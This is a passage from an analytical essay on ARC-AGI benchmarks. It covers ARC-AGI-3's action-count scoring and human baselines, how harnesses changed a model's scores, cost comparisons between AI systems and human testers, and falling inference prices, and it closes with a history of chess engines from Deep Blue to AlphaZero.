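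Each game has at least six levels. The first works as a tutorial, and random play sometimes wins it. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of the leading models, at 0.37%.

The designers count actions, meaning moves that affect the state of the game, but not reasoning or tool calls. They wanted to penalise brute force, and a player who blindly tries one thing after another uses many actions. A player who needs few actions also runs fewer risks, such as losing a life or progress. A key press is the same event whether a person or a machine makes it, so the count allows a direct comparison.

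Brute force had been a concern. In a 2025 preview competition, programs were tested on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small network that predicted which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by building a map of the states it had seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. For the full test, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps and kept a later level only if none of them won it.

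### Ten actions against a hundred

For each level that a machine completes, its score is

(human actions / machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If the human baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Machine's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 9 | 115% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The designers square the ratio because a machine that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%, which they thought too generous. The last row is only an illustration, because on the official leaderboard ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human action count to limit the cost of testing.

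A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with weight 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. A machine that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses. The final score is the average over all games.

The formula can put a weaker player ahead of a stronger one. Suppose one machine finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people need, while another matches people on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth. The first scores 25% and the second 40%, but anyone who cares mainly about what a system can do would rank the first higher.

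### Second-best player or median player

Published accounts disagree about which human the formula uses as its baseline because ARC Prize changed it. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. On 14 April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated six days later still describes the second-best player in its chapter on scoring, but gives the median in its chapter on human testing. ARC Prize has used the median since the change, including for Astra.

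ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could lock a player out of the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one of the best players partly measured luck. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

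ARC Prize takes the median over only the players who completed the level. If four did, the baseline is the third-best result, the slower of the middle two.

*momom2's Shortform* calls the launch claim of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis that gives the desired result, partly because the human baseline ignores everyone who failed. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that another critic thought ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low scores.

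ARC Prize's own data support the complaint about the baseline. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the hidden games are harder. In one public game, only 2 of 14 players finished. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means at least two people finished each game, and the typical tester would score well below 100%.

The complaint was fair about the March headlines. But a baseline that leaves out everyone who failed is harder to beat than an average person, so a machine that beats it has outperformed the average person.

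### Search that costs no actions

The score penalises trial and error in the game but not in the machine's own computing. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this efficiency, but Legg and Hutter's formula for the capability view makes the same distinction.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that takes advantage of this. Once it understands a level, it writes a Python program that searches for a complete path, then plays that path in one go. The search uses no actions, even if the program tries a million paths in its own copy of the game. In one run, the agent cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, and on the typical cleared level it used 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. In another run, where it had more information about the scene, the ratio was 0.68.

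Searching in a program's copy of the game helps only if the copy is right. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them by playing, which blind computing can't replace. But the total number of actions also includes those needed to reach the goal once the rules are clear, and a machine can reduce those by computing alone.

Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 20 moves. A person works out the rules in 10 moves, then wanders and needs 35 more to finish, 45 in total. A machine needs 20 moves to work out the rules, then computes the shortest path and finishes in 20 more, 40 in total. The machine gets the better score although it needed twice as much experience to learn the game. *ARC-AGI-3* records the shortest known solution for each game, so a researcher could separate the moves spent learning from the moves spent finishing, but the official score combines them.

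### Astra's two scores

A model's harness is the software around it during a test, and it decides what the model remembers and which tools it has. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. These are some of the results that ARC Prize published in September 2026 for the 55 semi-private games:

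| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost about half as much as the setting without reasoning and scored nearly twice as high. Presumably a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move is another paid request. More reasoning per decision lowered the total cost here, whereas o3's extra samples had only increased it.

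The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the tests that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Much of the money spent on the standard runs may have paid for Astra to redo reasoning it had already done.

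The comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% with an adapter against Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large jump. The gap is less certain if both use the adapter. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate that Sol would score about 30% with that kind of harness.

Does the credit for the 99.9% belong to the model? According to eWeek, when critics complained in the spring that the test denied models a proper harness, Chollet replied that the intelligence in the harness is human and the model merely executes it. There is good evidence that this is true of some harnesses. One that researchers had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a different game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the researchers' strategies suited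 only one of the two.

The reply is much weaker against OpenAI's adapter, which contains no strategies for these games and only preserves the model's own earlier reasoning. A human tester also remembers her earlier thinking. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports results with both, although in April it had planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. It still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

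### One run, three verdicts

Astra's run at the maximum setting with the adapter can be compared with people on both actions and money. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game.

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They attempted about nine games each, which comes to $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the electricity a brain would use. A brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per attempt.

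| Comparison | Astra's use as a multiple of a person's |
|---|---|
| Actions per level | about 0.5 |
| Price against a tester's pay | about 25 |
| Price against the brain's electricity | about 470,000 |

The same run was therefore frugal in experience and costly in money, and fantastically costly if one compares it with a brain's electricity.

ARC Prize considers the brain's energy a closer match for an AI's bill than a wage, since most of a wage pays people for their time and willingness. But the figure of 470,000 exaggerates the difference, because Astra's price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. It would be fairer to compare the energy each used. If electricity made up only 1% of Astra's price, which is a guess, Astra would have used nearly 5,000 times as much energy as the brain.

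The factor of 25 is uncertain too. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the fee as $115 to $140, and its records contain 2,893 attempts by 486 people, about six each instead of nine. At $130 a session and six games, an attempt costs nearly $22. People also failed more than half of their attempts. If they finished 42%, as on the public games, each finished game cost somewhere between $35 and $57, including the bonus. Astra finished almost every game, so it still cost perhaps six to nine times as much as people per finished game.

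### Expectations and reservations

ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because even a machine able to finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. It reports that brute-force approaches still need far more, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has worked out the rules. Astra's notes show that it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next.

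This is good evidence against blind search within the game. The designers intended a blind player to need many times as many actions as a human, and Astra used about half as many as a human. The low action count doesn't show that Astra did little computing between moves, or that the computing was well guided. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms, including programs to solve the maze and predict the patrols.

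ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalization, but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. TNW reported that Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, also said the evidence for general intelligence was lacking.

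Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he now expects artificial general intelligence sooner than before, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Astra's result came six months after the launch of the games, so he had presumably expected it to take about a year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he has long argued AI needs. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works. He expects Astra to do best where its answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. He called these first impressions very tentative. His impressions concern how far the result extends beyond the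 games, which counting actions can't settle.

### What every bill leaves out

All these figures cover only the resources used once the test starts. They leave out the enormous amount of text, computing and electricity used to train Astra, and what evolution and childhood have given people. Winchell counts the energy needed to keep knowledge but not the energy needed to acquire it. Google's energy figure for a prompt also excludes training, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

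Leaving out training matters most for actions, the resource on which Astra did best. Chollet's 2019 formula divides by priors *and* experience, while a count of actions covers only the experience gained in the game. A model trained on millions of similar games would need fewer actions in a new one. Its measured efficiency would rise even if it had become no better at learning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could have happened with the earlier tests. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on its own successful reasoning, and can repeat this for millions of puzzles.

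ARC Prize tries to control prior knowledge instead of measuring it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on things that people everywhere understand, such as objects, simple geometry and gravity. The designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. They also looked for any single program that could solve two games and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Such a program would mean the games were probably too similar.

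Including the cost of training would require deciding how to divide it among the model's uses. Suppose training a model costs a billion dollars. Dividing that over a trillion questions adds a tenth of a cent to each, while dividing it over only the 55 games adds about $18 million to each.

The same problem arises for humans. A growing brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $700 at ARC Prize's rate, and somebody would have to decide how much of that to assign to a single game. The 3.85 billion years of natural selection that Yudkowsky counts against evolution would be even harder to divide, because every living person shares them.

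If enough people use a model, the money and energy spent on training it become small per question, so leaving them out may not distort the comparison much. Experience is different, because practice on similar games replaces exploration in a new one, however many people use the model. Astra's low action count is therefore good evidence of fast learning only to the extent that the hidden games were unlike anything in its training.

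## What follows when the same ability becomes cheap

The capability side can answer complaints about o3's bill by pointing out that the price of reaching any given score has fallen steeply every year since companies began selling access to language models. On this view, an answer that costs thousands of dollars now will later cost cents. If solving a puzzle for two cents is evidence of intelligence, it would be strange to dismiss the same solution because it came two years earlier and cost more.

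ARC Prize made the same forecast in December 2024, when it advised readers of its o3 report to plan for the machine to become competitive with human work fairly soon.

### From $4,560 to two cents

A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above the larger o3 run. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize's announcement, which put the efficiency improvement at about 390 times in one year. Prices have since dropped much further. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, brought out V4 Flash 0731 in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* puts its cost at two cents a puzzle. These are ARC Prize's figures for the semi-private sets:

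| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85% | $1.87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |

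On ARC-AGI-1, the price of a score in the high eighties fell by a factor of roughly 230,000 in nineteen months.

The yearly contest, which tightly limits computing, shows the same change through rising scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest's limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, which is about 42 cents each.

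These prices are a problem for anyone who wants to measure intelligence in dollars. V4 Flash scores well above the average person's 64% on ARC-AGI-1 and about the same as the average person's 60% on ARC-AGI-2. It is also at least 50 times cheaper than a person, using ARC Prize's lowest estimate of human cost, $2 a puzzle. By the foundation's 2025 definition, it should count as more intelligent than the average person, at least on these puzzles. Anyone who finds that absurd needs an objection other than cost, such as how much the system practised.

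### What the ratio of 390 compares

ARC Prize has priced the unreleased o3 preview three times, each time from the list price of another model. The first estimate matches the list price of o1. In March 2025, it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize told TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro. The last row below uses GPT-5.2 Pro's own price for both systems, so its ratio is a ratio of tokens.

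| Price list used for the preview | Per million tokens | Larger o3 run, per puzzle | Times GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | about $60 | $3,420 | 290 |
| o1-pro | about $600 | $34,200 | 2,900 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $4,560 | 390 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $168 | $9,580 | 820 |

The preview generated the same 57 million tokens per puzzle in every row. ARC Prize last switched price lists on 10 December 2025, one day before OpenAI announced GPT-5.2. Under the previous price list, the improvement would have been 2,900 times. The foundation updated only part of its own table, where the smaller run on the public puzzles still works out at about $600 per million tokens. The table therefore lists six samples at $26 a puzzle on the hidden set and $167 on the public set, although the public puzzles took fewer tokens each.

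GPT-5.2 Pro was far cheaper than the larger o3 run on any of these price lists. But the ratio between their costs varies by a factor of ten depending on which list is used, a choice unrelated to either model.

The token counts are more informative. At $168 per million tokens, $11.64 buys about 69,000 tokens, roughly one long o3 sample instead of a thousand. But GPT-5.2 Pro costs twelve times the ordinary GPT-5.2's $14 per million tokens, and some of that premium may pay for parallel attempts whose tokens aren't billed separately. If all of it does, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote about 830,000 tokens per puzzle, still about 70 times fewer than the preview.

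The ratio is also large because the larger o3 run gained only about 1.6 points per doubling of computing. At that rate, a model that scores 1.6 points higher at every budget can reach any given score for half the price. A 390-fold fall in price is about 8.6 halvings, so it is nearly the same improvement as scoring about 14 points higher on an equal budget, though it sounds much more dramatic. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points more than the six-sample o3 run and cost a little less than half as much.

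### Prices on other tests

ARC could be unusual, since many teams have worked hard on it. Epoch AI studied price declines on six other benchmarks. For each milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it listed the models that later reached at least that score for less money. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their prices and calculated the yearly decline from the slope.

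GPT-4 scored 33% on the science questions in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, 21 months later, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost $0.12, about 310 times less. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a price decline of 40 times a year, which is somewhat high, since the first and last prices alone give about 27 times a year. Across 21 milestones, the yearly decline ranges from 9 to 900 times, with a median of about 50.

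No price fell by a factor of 900 in a year. That figure seems to be extrapolated from the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on the same science questions, which fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 seven months later. That is a factor of about 60, and a full year at the same pace would give 900. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are all recent and may not persist.

The study also measures the price per token, while o3's bill was high because it used so many tokens. Studies of the cost of a correct answer are more relevant to o3. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 3.2 a year on the harder AIME exam.

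The number of tokens needed for a fixed score has fallen too. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of a later piece by Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on university-level mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini got about 27% right at a high reasoning setting, using 43 million tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score at a low setting, using 5 million.

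### Meanwhile, the best results cost more

All of these studies hold the ability fixed. The price of the best available ability may be rising, and Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

Ord tried to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports each model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by the hours a person would need, to get an hourly wage for the model. He read the costs off a METR chart that shows how far each model gets as spending rises. Every model on the chart has a point where its hourly wage is lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot, and beyond that each extra dollar buys less.

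| System | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

On the same chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour, almost regardless of task length. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of leading agents is rising exponentially. He compared headline results to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

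He acknowledged that the chart covers few models and that METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI prices from o1's, so o3 may really be several times cheaper. There is also evidence against him. Even with spending per task capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of task that models can complete has kept doubling about every three months. Extra spending may let models complete even longer tasks, but it doesn't seem to drive the trend.

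Ord's picture is compatible with falling prices, because a lab can spend more each year on its most impressive result while last year's result becomes cheap. The capability side's reply depends only on the falling prices. But rising spending means that the most capable system at any moment will often look wasteful, and someone who judges it by its cost will keep underrating what cheap systems can do a year or two later.

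### Why the price fell

A lower price can have several causes, and they mean very different things to someone who equates intelligence with efficiency.

The simplest way for the same ability to become cheaper is through lower hardware prices and competition among sellers. These don't change the model, just as switching to a different price list doesn't, so its intelligence would appear to rise only if it were measured in dollars.

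Cheaper hardware probably explains little of the ARC record. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, halving every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At the faster rate, prices fall by a factor of 1.9 in a year, far short of the factor of 390 on ARC. GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost more than the price ARC Prize assigned to the preview's. Token prices for top models also still go up, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. However, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra cost about the same as its predecessor on a set of coding tasks because it used a third of the tokens. If hardware were the main cause, the price of every milestone in Epoch AI's study should have fallen at about the same rate, but the rates ranged from 9 to 900 times a year.

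Better guidance is the cause that matters most on the efficiency view, which counts it as a real gain in intelligence. A model that needs 69,000 tokens where an earlier one used 57 million has presumably learned to try fewer things that don't work, which is what Newell and Simon meant by choosing well what to do next. Ord applied the efficiency standard in April 2025, when o3-mini impressed him by breaking the earlier trend with about 1,000 times less computation.

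People can also provide the guidance. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short programs that fit a puzzle's examples. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, using thirty seconds on an ordinary processor, which is over 5,000 times cheaper than the best contest entries of 2025. A program can therefore rely almost entirely on search and still cost very little.

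The remaining cause of lower costs is training aimed at the test, which makes a system cheaper to run on ARC puzzles and perhaps on nothing else. Cost per puzzle leaves out the cost of this training, so a system can improve on that measure through practice that Chollet's 2019 formula penalizes.

There are signs that this played a large part. One entry in the 2026 contest was a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch and less than a tenth the size of the very small Llama model in the voting experiments. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private set. A model that small can't know much about the world, so it presumably learned the puzzles and little else. Poetiq, whose refinement loop raised Gemini's score, drew a related complaint. Its loop reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, and the company said the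 model had no special training, but The Decoder reports that an observer objected that the method was specific to ARC.

The causes have different effects. Cheaper chips lower the price of every task but don't change the number of tokens used. Better general guidance reduces the number of tokens on many kinds of task, as it did on the university mathematics. Training for one test lowers the price on that test, but the price rises again when someone writes a new one. ARC partly fits this last pattern, since leading models did far worse on each new version when it launched. But they have recovered faster each time, which training on old puzzles alone wouldn't explain.

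### Whether the cheap system vindicates the expensive one

Even if better guidance accounts for most of the lower cost, and V4 Flash is intelligent by any standard, it is a different model from the o3 preview, so its low price is evidence only about V4 Flash. A thief who opens a lock by trying every number is no cleverer because a second thief opens it by guessing the owner's birthday. The preview itself got cheaper only on paper, when its price went from $34,200 to $4,560 a puzzle.

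This objection seems right about who deserves credit. An expensive success shows that somebody can build a machine with a certain ability, and perhaps that a cheap one is coming, but not that the first machine had the qualities that later made the ability cheap. The reply from falling prices is therefore a strong reason to expect cheaper machines with the same ability, but it gives little support to the claim that the preview was intelligent.

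The case for counting expensive search as evidence of intelligence is stronger when the cheap system learned from the expensive one. A lab can run a costly search, keep the reasoning that led to right answers and train the next model on it, so that the next model reaches answers more directly. In that case the first system found the guidance that the second one uses. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used anything from the o3 preview's runs to train later models, so this is only a possibility for o3.

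The forecast was open to doubt in December 2024. Some people objected that doing something for a million dollars is weak evidence that anyone will soon do it cheaply. They pointed out that GPT-4 hadn't become a thousand times cheaper five months after its release, and that they knew of no version of DeepMind's AlphaZero that needed a thousand times less computing, even after six years or more. Others replied that labs normally make a model efficient before they announce it, but OpenAI had shown o3 well before its release, so it probably hadn't done this work yet.

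Epoch AI's rates give a rough estimate of how long the price would take to fall from $4,560 to the $5 that a person charged, a factor of about 900. It would take about 21 months at the median rate of a 50-fold fall per year, and a little over three years at the slowest rate of a 9-fold fall per year. The sceptics were right that five months was far too optimistic, but within nineteen months the price had fallen past $5 to two cents.

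It's less clear that the expensive mathematics of 2026 will get cheaper in the same way. At the median rate, the cost of a search like the one for the Navier–Stokes proof would fall from $6.5 million to about $2,600 in two years. But those rates come from tests with hundreds of similar questions, which labs can use to practise and measure progress. Nobody needs to find the Navier–Stokes proof again, since anyone can now read it. The forecast therefore has to be about other problems of similar difficulty, and those are hard to identify.

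### Chess, from Deep Blue to the phone

In chess, expensive search gave an early view of an ability that became cheap twelve years later. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose hardware. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

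The saving came mostly from better guidance, because programmers had found better ways to judge a position and to drop bad lines early. AlphaZero went further in the same direction. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against about 60 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional program. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Counting positions overstates AlphaZero's efficiency, though, because it ran each one through a large neural network on specialised chips, which took far more arithmetic per position. Stockfish later added a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

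AlphaZero also needed extensive training to learn how to guide its search. It started with only the rules and played about 44 million games against itself, with thousands of chips generating the games for some nine hours. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero used computation selectively during play, but it was a very slow learner by Chollet's standard, which counts experience.

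There is little sign that the phone program impressed people far more than Deep Blue did, as it should have if a lower cost made a system more intelligent. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and he noted in the same essay that a $50 program for a home computer could by then beat most grandmasters. The lower price didn't lead him to think better of the machines. Deep Blue's defenders didn't wait for a cheaper version either. McDermott, who later defended the lookup table, wrote within days of the 1997 match that denying that Deep Blue thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

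AlphaZero changed some opinions. Kasparov admired its dynamic style and took it as a sign that machines could be experts themselves, not only tools for experts. AlphaZero needed more expensive hardware than its rivals at the time, but he was responding to how it played and to the fact that it had taught itself. Chess programs now cost almost nothing, and people still disagree about whether Deep Blue was intelligent, for much the same reasons as in 1997.
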